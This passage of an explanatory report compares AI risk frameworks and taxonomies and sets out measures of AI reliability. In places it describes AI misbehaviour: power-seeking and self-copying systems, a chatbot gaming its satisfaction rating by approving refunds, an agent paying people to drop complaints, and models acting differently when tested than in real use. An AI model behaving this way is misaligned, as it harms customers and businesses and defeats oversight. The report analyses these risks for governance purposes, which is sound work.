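China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published in 2024, divides risks by where they come from. Inherent risks come from the models and algorithms, the data or the systems. Application risks come from use, and the framework sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Version 2.0, from 2025, adds a third class for the wider effects of AI on society, the environment and ethics. The framework is guidance, not law, and pairs its risks with technical countermeasures.

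The Chinese framework is more explicit about loss of control than NIST's list. Its first version describes future systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. It places this risk under ethical risks, whereas PwC lists "rogue" AI under control, so a company that matches the two schemes by heading alone would miss the connection. Version 2.0 of the framework also includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

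Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists five kinds of harm: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. These are things an agent does, so a deployer can look for them in the agent's logs.

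The Singaporean framework also ties risk to what an agent can reach and do. An agent that can only read the retailer's order database is less risky than one that can also issue refunds, and a refund that staff can reverse is less risky than a payment they can't. The framework therefore recommends limiting the agent's powers before deployment, making named people accountable, adding technical safeguards, and teaching users their own responsibilities. For the retailer's chatbot, this is more useful than the EU's tiers, which don't distinguish reading a database from moving money. But the five harms do little to separate the reasons an agent might act without authorisation. A confused agent, one tricked by an attacker and one with aims of its own would all fall under the same heading.

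### Why one system can get three verdicts

Many companies have to work with several frameworks at once, and consultants offer crosswalks, tables that match the categories of one to those of another. Dhiman's paper, from August 2026, argues that these tables hide important differences between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act. It compares the three on five layers:

| Layer | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
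|---|---|---|---|
| Normative purpose: what it is for | Responsible management of AI | Trustworthy AI | Protecting health, safety and fundamental rights; a common EU market |
| Governance subject: what it governs | The organisation's management system | The AI system and the setting in which people use it | AI systems, and companies according to their role |
| Risk logic: how to judge risk | Assessment by the organisation, with regular improvement | Measurement in context, repeated over time | Legal tiers fixed in advance by purpose |
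| Control architecture: which safeguards | 38 safeguards, audits, corrective action | Outcomes under the four functions | Bans and legal requirements |
| Evidence and assurance: what proves it | Certificate and audit trail | Risk registers, measurements and evaluations | Technical documents, logs and declarations of conformity |

The third layer explains most of the disagreement about risk. One of Dhiman's examples is a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. The AI Act classifies the system as high-risk simply because Annex III lists credit scoring. Suppose the bank then follows NIST's functions and finds that the model makes few errors, that it treats different groups alike, and that loan officers review every refusal. It records a low remaining risk. If an auditor checks the bank against ISO/IEC 42001 and finds that nobody has assessed how the system affects applicants, the bank also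 has a fault in its management system to correct.

All three verdicts can be right because one concerns the system's purpose, another its measured behaviour, and the third the organisation around it. The retailer's chatbot, by contrast, is only limited-risk in law, but its measured risk could be considerable if it can send money to any account.

Dhiman recommends recording all three verdicts and never averaging them, so that a good measurement cannot cancel a legal duty. The same evidence can still support all three. A bias test of the credit model can support the bank's fairness policy under the ISO standard, serve as a measurement under NIST's framework and go into the documents the Act requires. But the ISO certificate doesn't prove that the credit system complies with the Act. Only standards that the EU formally adopts for this purpose will give companies a legal presumption of compliance,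 and Dhiman notes that these are arriving slowly.

The comparison is based on documents, and nobody has yet tested in companies whether the scheme saves work. Dhiman also proposes eight areas of governance common to the three frameworks, including data, security, suppliers, and "human oversight and autonomy". Only that last area has an obvious place for loss of control, and Dhiman acknowledges that all three frameworks only partly cover AI agents.

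### Where the frameworks stand in late 2026

NIST has not finished revising its framework, although some websites report otherwise. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a published version 2.0, while CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* describes a draft dated 8 April 2026 with a section on agents. NIST's site shows neither. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0 as "being revised" and lists a different document for 7 April, a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure. NIST still said in August that the revision was in progress, and it appears not to have published a finished version by early December.

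Politics as well as technology will shape the revision. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. If NIST did the same with the generative AI profile, the entries on information integrity and environmental impacts would be the most likely to be removed. A company could then lose two headings from its checklist even though the risks had not changed.

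NIST's work on agents is spread over several documents. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI that focuses on agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks, and it proposes future work that includes clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do after an incident. NIST seems to have no profile for agents like the one it has for generative AI. It had neither announced nor scheduled one in spring 2026, according to *NIST AI 600-1*, an unsigned online guide to the generative AI profile.

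OCC (2026) is a more specific framework for US banks, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It tells examiners how to evaluate banks' use of AI in areas such as lending, payments and customer service. Its headings resemble a bank's departments, including privacy, compliance, vendor risk, cybersecurity and internal audit. It gives an example of an AI-specific risk for each component and a method for sorting AI agents into tiers.

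In the EU, lawmakers agreed in May 2026 on a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the supporting standards were late. Dhiman and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* give these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans; duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
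| 2 December 2026 | New bans concerning AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The bank with the credit model therefore has about a year before the high-risk duties begin. Legal duties for developers of large general-purpose models began in August 2025 and already apply to models released since then.

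### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

Recent NIST documents use "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier ones used "AI". The change follows President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, which is meant to "replace the term" artificial intelligence (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order applies to federal agencies' reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. Existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are.

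The order renames AI "superintelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition of AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes that definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes the refund chatbot and a simple credit-scoring model. Giella notes that the technology industry typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

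The two meanings of "SI" are easy to confuse in a document about risk. When NIST lists super intelligence beside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains as a field of technology risk, it means ordinary AI. A manager who takes an "SI incident" to be a machine escaping human control could conclude that NIST's guidance doesn't apply to a chatbot. Someone looking for guidance on loss of control could wrongly assume that every SI document covers it.

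Even NIST does not yet use the terms consistently. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a topic page dating from 2017, has the new title but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI, with comments open until 22 February 2027. Outside the federal government, California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A compliance team that searches only for "AI" could miss the uplift draft, so it will need to search for both terms and check what they mean in each document.

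## How researchers describe threats from AI

Researchers also publish lists of AI risks, and their headings vary as much as those of companies and regulators. The largest attempt to combine these lists is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain. It shows which risks the literature covers and which it often leaves out. Other researchers have divided AI threats into a few broad causes, and some have worked out step by step how a particular harm could happen.

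### 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks

For the database described in *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. The searches returned 17,288 records, which machine-learning software ranked so that those most likely to be relevant came first. The team screened 7,945 titles and abstracts, stopping when they no longer found relevant documents. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, experts had recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.

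The team then copied out every category and subcategory of risk in these documents, which gave 1,725 entries. The first public version, from August 2024, had about 770, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Some entries overlap, so they cover fewer than 1,725 distinct risks. For example, if one document lists "privacy risks" and another lists the leaking of sensitive information, the database has two entries for much the same thing.

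Most of the repository's sources are academic papers and preprints, and 15 are reports from governments, companies and other organisations. PwC, McKinsey and EY are not among the listed authors, so the repository is a fairly independent check on the consultancies' lists. But its percentages reflect what researchers and public bodies write about, which may differ from what companies worry about.

Some of the 74 frameworks sort risks by cause and others by the harm that results. Slattery and colleagues could not fit both kinds into one scheme, so they built two taxonomies and classified each entry in both where its description allowed. They started each taxonomy from a published scheme, tried to sort the entries with it, changed it where entries did not fit, and repeated the process. For harms, they started from a widely cited 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues.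 None of its six areas covered failures of AI system safety, so the team added a seventh.

### The causal taxonomy

The taxonomy of causes asks three questions about each risk. Slattery and colleagues give these shares for the 1,480 entries that had enough detail:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | AI system 42%; people 38%; both together or unclear 20% |
| Is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes ("intentional") 35%; no ("unintentional") 35%; unclear 30% |
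| When does the risk occur? | After deployment 62%; before deployment 13%; both or unclear 25% |

The most common combination is a person causing harm on purpose with a deployed system (18%), followed by a deployed system causing harm by accident (14%). Deployed systems that cause harm on purpose account for 5%.

The three questions can separate risks that look identical in a register and cause the same loss but need different safeguards. Suppose the retailer's entry reads "chatbot approves refunds it shouldn't". A customer may have lied to the chatbot, which makes the cause human, intentional and after deployment. The chatbot may have misread the returns policy, in which case the cause is the AI system and the harm is unintentional. The developer may have trained it on bad examples, a human mistake made before deployment. Or the chatbot may approve the refunds because it has learned that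 generous ones raise its satisfaction rating. This case counts as intentional because the payout is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether or not the chatbot has anything like human intentions.

The questions work less well when people and AI systems cause harm together. If a tired employee approves a refund that the chatbot recommended, neither "human" nor "AI" is a good answer. Slattery and colleagues put these cases under "other", along with vague entries, and acknowledge that many real risks come from such interactions.

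### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

The second taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. The bracketed figures in the table show how many source documents mention each subdomain.

| Domain | Subdomains (share of documents) | Share of all entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination (63%); toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) | 14% | 70% |
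| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy (56%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (34%) | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information (37%); loss of a shared picture of reality (16%) | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud and targeted manipulation (37%) | 16% | 73% |
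| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%); loss of human agency (34%) | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power (41%); inequality and worse jobs (44%); devaluation of human effort (32%); competitive races (21%); governance failure (27%); environmental harm (38%) | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) | 26% | 78% |

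On average, a document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. A company that adopts only one framework will therefore probably miss many of these risks. Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a system's design.

The subdomain closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It accounts for 7% of all entries, and about half the documents leave it out. Those that omit it include NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI and documents from the insurer Allianz (2018) and IBM (2025). IBM's document is otherwise broad, covering 16 subdomains.

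A summary at the level of domains would hide this gap. In the largest domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", NIST's entries concern lack of transparency, and IBM's concern transparency and robustness. A manager could mark the whole domain as covered after testing how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, without asking whether it might pursue a goal nobody gave it.

Researchers also describe the risk of AI pursuing its own goals differently from ordinary failures. In 87% of the entries on false information, an AI system causes the harm, mostly by accident. In 51% of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals, an AI system causes harm intentionally. Intentional harm by an AI system is the most common combination of cause and intent in only one other subdomain, dangerous capabilities. A business list that treats every fault in a system as an error has no category for this kind of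 harm.

The percentages don't measure how likely or severe a risk is, and they depend on how finely each author divides the risks. Splitting discrimination into five subcategories adds five entries, for example, while listing "misalignment" adds one. A single researcher coded each entry, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

### Where the schemes agree and differ

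Twenty-four subdomains are useful for a checklist but too many for seeing how threats differ in kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote to inform governments, uses three groups:

- Malicious use covers criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
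- Systemic risks cover effects on labour markets and on human autonomy.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The paper concerns harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, but its definitions also work for smaller harms. Misuse occurs when a user instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes occur when the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

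Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, so it does not have to mean that a model is scheming. The word also covers a model with a learned "instinctive" bias and one that has come to believe through training that a harmful action is good.

An older division comes from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. Its four groups are malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. A race can make developers or states neglect safety, and organisational risks include accidents at a developer with poor safety practices. More recently, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have used misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The groups match roughly as follows:

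| Cause of harm | International report | DeepMind | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person wants to do harm | Malicious use | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| An AI system acts against its developers' intent | Malfunctions | Misalignment | Loss of control | Rogue AIs |
| Someone or something makes an error | Malfunctions | Mistakes | Accidents | Organisational risks |
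| Many actors together produce the harm | Systemic risks | Structural risks | Systemic risks | AI race |

All four schemes separate people who want to do harm from other causes of harm. They differ most in where they place loss of control, which the international report groups with unreliable software under "malfunctions". That grouping is probably the least helpful for a company, because the two problems need different safeguards. Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes because there is no adversary. A misaligned system, however, may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. The international report notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

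DeepMind's plan for misalignment has two lines of defence. The developer first tries to train a system that has the right aims, then restricts and monitors it as if it were an untrusted insider. Companies already protect their payments databases from dishonest employees in this second way.

Misuse and misalignment also need separate treatment, since reducing one can make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. This could happen because a system that reliably does what people ask is also more useful to a criminal. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

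The international report uses "systemic" for the effects of widespread AI use across society, while the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the Act's definition and finds 13 categories of systemic risk in 86 academic documents. One category is "control", which covers misalignment and rogue AI. Loss of control is therefore a systemic risk in EU law, but the international report classifies it as a malfunction.

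A real case can also fall into more than one group. Shah and colleagues call their groups "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. In such a case, they recommend starting with the safeguards for both misuse and misalignment.

For the retailer, DeepMind's four groups are probably the most practical, because each one suggests a different response. Suppose its agent pays refunds to the wrong people. If the agent misread an account number, the retailer needs an automatic check of account details. If a customer talked the agent into paying, the retailer needs better fraud detection. If the agent pays people to drop complaints because it is trying to keep complaints low, the retailer needs to limit the agent's access and monitor what it does. The structural case is harder, because no single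 company could fix it by repairing its own system. Customers' AI agents might flood every retailer with claims, and the retailers' agents might respond by refusing more of them, until honest customers cannot get their money back.

### Building a pathway from cause to outcome

These groups name causes without showing how a cause leads to a disaster. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tries to describe the steps in between for six risks. For each, Chin identifies a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence, much like the source, event and harm in a good register entry. Chin calls the method "risk pathway modelling" because "threat modelling" can imply that there must be an attacker. In its broader sense, "threat model" also covers harms without one.

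Chin first describes each risk along seven dimensions. The table compares chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks with gradual loss of control, in which society becomes so dependent on AI that people can no longer direct events.

| Dimension | Question | CBRN attack | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Intentional | Unintentional |
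| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Succeeds | Variable |
| Entity | Do people or AI systems cause it? | People | Variable |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or many? | One | Many |
| Linearity | Does cause lead directly to effect, or through feedback and cascades? | Directly | Feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Do the effects stay with those involved, or spill over to others? | Stay | Stay |
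| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of another effect? | Direct | Variable |

Each answer suggests certain safeguards. Intentional misuse calls for checks on who the customers are, while risks with many agents call for a map of how the agents interact. But Chin acknowledges that the answers are partly a matter of judgement. Chin's summary table labels gradual loss of control "competent" and "first-order", but the main text labels it "variable" on both counts. Describing the effects of a biological weapon as staying with those involved is also odd, because most victims would have nothing to do with the AI.

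Chin then traces a pathway to gradual loss of control, in which AI with general capabilities (the hazard) displaces human labour (the event) and people lose their autonomy (the consequence). The table below applies Chin's outline to the retailer and adds some possible responses.

| Step | What happens | At the retailer | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Developers release AI that can do many kinds of work | A supplier offers agents for refunds, purchasing and pricing | Developers, though most people want the capability |
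| 2. Adoption | Companies use it widely | Competitors cut their costs with agents, so the retailer does too | Companies, by choosing which decisions to hand over |
| 3. Displacement | AI takes over jobs that people could live on | The retailer dismisses the staff who know how to do the work | Companies, by keeping some skilled staff; governments, through labour policy |
| 4. Loss of income | People cannot find other work that pays for basic needs | Former staff and many customers have little to spend | Governments, by securing people's incomes |
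| 5. Loss of autonomy | People depend on an economy that they no longer direct | Managers approve decisions they cannot check or replace | Governments and the public, but with much less power than before |

This pathway does not require an AI system to disobey anyone. The retailer could still switch off its agents after step 3, but that would be of little practical use because nobody would be left to do the agents' work. Safeguards against rogue systems, such as monitoring for forbidden actions, would not detect a problem.

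The pathway also shows where safeguards are likely to work. Against a biological attack, developers can limit what an AI design tool does, and governments can prepare for a pandemic. Gradual loss of control is harder to address early because the hazard is a capability that people mostly want. Chin expects most of the work to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs.

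Chin uses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a historical comparison. A single large sell order and the reactions of high-frequency trading algorithms helped wipe out almost $1 trillion in US share value. The crash took minutes but came after traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms, which supports the idea that slow adoption can lead to a sudden failure. The crash is much weaker evidence for a lasting loss of autonomy, because prices recovered in less than half an hour.

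The MIT repository splits loss of control in a similar way. Slattery and colleagues coded Chin's paper under "AI pursuing its own goals" and "loss of human agency and autonomy", presumably because Chin covers both sudden and gradual loss of control. A company that looks for loss of control only under system failures will miss the gradual kind, which can happen while every system works.

### Are the pathways too speculative to use?

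A risk manager could reasonably object that nobody can score the five steps above. The likelihood of the outcome through this pathway would be a product of conditional probabilities:

P(outcome) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 5, given steps 1–4)

Step 1 has arguably happened already. If each of the other four steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all four happening is about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. People could easily disagree by that much about events that have never happened, so they could rate the same risk near the middle of the register's likelihood scale or close to the bottom. The calculation also leaves out any other route to the same outcome. Chin does not estimate probabilities or severity for any of the six risks.

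Some pathways are openly speculative. Chin illustrates sudden loss of control with a work of fiction in which a superintelligent system creates bioweapons and builds drones. Chin concedes that people who argue for this scenario usually don't spell out the physical steps and treat disaster as the default outcome once superintelligence exists. Xavier (2026) warns in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* against broad restrictions based only on speculative claims.

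Researchers reply that waiting is also risky. The international report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to severe harms, because people must choose preventive measures before such harms occur. To limit speculation, they plan for capabilities they can foresee arising from current methods and leave new risks from superintelligence to later work.

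The evidence is also stronger for some risks than for others. The international report finds robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for some future risks rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. It concluded that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control, but it used evidence from before December 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, finds that model evaluations, incident records and expert assessments all show growing pressure from the risks of the most advanced AI.

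One partial answer to the problem of scoring is to ask experts for probabilities, as the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* did with a panel of 272. Another is to measure something earlier in the pathway. For misuse, Shah and colleagues ask which capabilities an attacker would need, test whether a model has them, and set a threshold at which the developer must add safeguards. The test can show that a model can't yet help with an attack, but not how likely an attack is.

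Developers are better placed than deployers to run such tests. Xavier recommends that public bodies using AI adopt "if-then" triggers, which set out in advance what the organisation will do when a particular capability or pattern of incidents appears. Companies could use them too. For example, the retailer might decide that if its agents handle more than 90% of refunds without staff, employees must process refunds by hand one day a month. It could set this rule without estimating the probability that humanity loses its autonomy, and the practice would also help during an ordinary outage.

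## Performance risks: errors, bias, opacity and drift

Performance risk is the risk that a system gives wrong, biased, unexplained or unstable results. Companies can probably measure it better than any other category of AI risk, and business and research lists largely include the same performance risks. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a research taxonomy, the AI Risk Atlas, whose dimensions include accuracy, fairness, robustness and explainability. PwC's performance heading covers nearly the same topics.

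### Errors and bias

A model learns patterns from examples, so it tends to make mistakes when the examples were wrong or when a new case is unlike them. A chatbot can also hallucinate. The basic measure is simple:

error rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers checked

The retailer with the refund chatbot could take 1,000 past requests, have experienced staff agree on the right decision for each, and run the chatbot on them. If it gets 30 wrong, its error rate is 3%, give or take about one percentage point because this is only a sample. The retailer needs to count wrong approvals, which cost it money, separately from wrong refusals, which cost its customers money. The size of each mistake matters too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, and average accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

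Bias, in this category, usually means that a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. It can arise because the training data contain few examples from a group, or because past decisions treated the group unfairly. Suppose the retailer checks 10,000 decisions and separates them by the customer's language:

| Customers | Decisions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
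| Write in English | 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
| Write in another language | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 340 | 3.4% |

The chatbot is 96.6% accurate overall, but it gets almost a third of the smaller group's requests wrong. If an update halved the error rate for English speakers, overall accuracy would rise to about 97.6%, but accuracy for the smaller group would not change.

A small test could easily miss this. A random sample of 200 decisions would include only about ten from the smaller group, and those ten would have a 15% chance of containing one error or none. The retailer should check extra cases from small groups. It should also compare wrong refusals separately, because two groups can have the same error rate even if one group's errors are mostly refunds it isn't owed and the other's are mostly wrong refusals.

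Removing sensitive data from the system doesn't solve the problem of bias. Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* points out that a model may infer race or gender from other information. The company also needs to know who belongs to which group before it can compare error rates. Deloitte describes the conflict between testing for bias and limiting the use of personal data as a key challenge under EU law.

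### Opacity and drift

A system is opaque when people can't tell why it reached a result. A large model's results depend on a huge number of learned values, none of which corresponds to a rule that a manager could read. Opacity has no standard measure, but a company can test whether an explanation is true. If a chatbot refuses a refund "because the item came back after 30 days", staff can change the return date to day 10 and rerun the request. If the chatbot still refuses, the date wasn't the whole reason. The share of explanations that pass this test is a usable but weak measure, because an explanation can pass and still leave out other factors.

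Drift is a change in the data or in the system's behaviour after launch. Customers may start asking about a new product, or the supplier may replace the model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) encountered a model replacement while working on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of simple tasks. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions, but by the main evaluation, requests for that model went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They knew about the switch and left the older model out of the results. A retailer might notice only that its chatbot had started to answer differently.

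The retailer can tell the two kinds of drift apart by running a fixed set of test cases every month and having staff check a sample of recent decisions. If the test score falls, the system has changed. If the score holds but staff find more errors, the requests have probably changed. These checks have to be regular because Deloitte warns that automation can produce large numbers of silent errors with no clear trigger for an alarm.

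### Banks' model risk management

Banks had formal procedures for most of these problems long before chatbots. They use statistical models to approve loans, value investments and decide how much capital to set aside. In April 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, issued banks *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. The two main causes it gives are errors that make a model's outputs inaccurate for its purpose, and people using a sound model wrongly or misunderstanding its limits.

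SR 11-7 asks banks to validate models in three ways, which resemble the measures above:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness examines the design, the documentation and the evidence behind the chosen methods. An opaque model makes this difficult.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. For example, a bank checks how many borrowers defaulted against the number its model predicted.
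- Ongoing monitoring looks for changes in products, clients or markets that could make the model unsuitable, which is a check for drift.

Bias has no step of its own here, and US banks deal with discrimination in lending mainly under separate laws.

SR 11-7 also requires "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who know the subject, have a reason to find faults and have enough influence to get them fixed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* explains that a model's users can't do this job alone because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The retailer's refunds team would quickly notice a chatbot that pays out too much, but would be less likely to question one that wrongly refuses refunds, because that makes the team's figures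 look better. Somebody outside the team therefore needs to check the refusals.

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but is looser. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing depend on the model and its use. SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also defines model risk more narrowly than SR 11-7 did, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so a lender's unfair refusals would fit the definition less clearly unless they cost the bank money.

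SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, such as a bank's customer chatbot, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, such as those used for credit scoring. The exclusion makes some sense because the old methods suit models that produce a number. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the real one, but there is no single outcome to compare with a chatbot's paragraph, which may also be different the next time. However, the exclusion left banks with little specific guidance on the fastest-changing systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

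The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with its framework for examiners, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management may still be useful for these systems, but banks may adapt them to models that suppliers update continuously or that give varying answers. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework sets no requirements for banks.

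The November framework also ranks systems differently from SR 26-2, which excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model. The OCC tells examiners that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Like Singapore's framework for AI agents, the OCC ties risk to what a system can do, which is the more useful guide for a company deciding what to check first.

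### Consistency and robustness

Reliability researchers measure things that a single error rate leaves out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practices in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions?
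- Robustness: does it keep working when a tool fails, a date format changes, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"?
- Predictability: when the agent reports 80% confidence, is it right about 80% of the time?
- Safety: how often does it break a rule, and how bad are the consequences?

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why this is different from accuracy. They run each task several times, find the success rate p for that task, and average this quantity over all tasks:

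consistency = (2p − 1)²

Suppose one agent always succeeds at half of the retailer's tasks and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds half the time on each task. Both are 50% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. The retailer can use the first agent by giving staff the tasks it fails. The second is much harder to use because nobody knows in advance which cases need checking.

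PwC's "unstable performance" corresponds to consistency and robustness together. Predictability partly substitutes for an explanation, since staff can concentrate on the decisions in which the system has low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. The likelihood-and-impact grid has the same problem with rare, severe risks.

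They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### Small errors over many steps

Reliability becomes more important as systems do longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then:

chance of completing n steps without an error = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
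|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time sounds dependable, but it would finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about one time in three. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

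number of steps ≈ ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. A check after each step that catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes would give the 99% agent the same improvement.

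The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in the main test had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before they answer did not. A company's agent may therefore do worse than pⁿ predicts if it runs on an older or cheaper model.

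*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the formula "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that long tasks tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. One cause it describes is that an agent on a long task may compress its notes to save space and lose a restriction that hasn't come up recently. The retailer's agent could lose a $100 refund limit this way, so the limit belongs in the payment software as well as in the agent's instructions.

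### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

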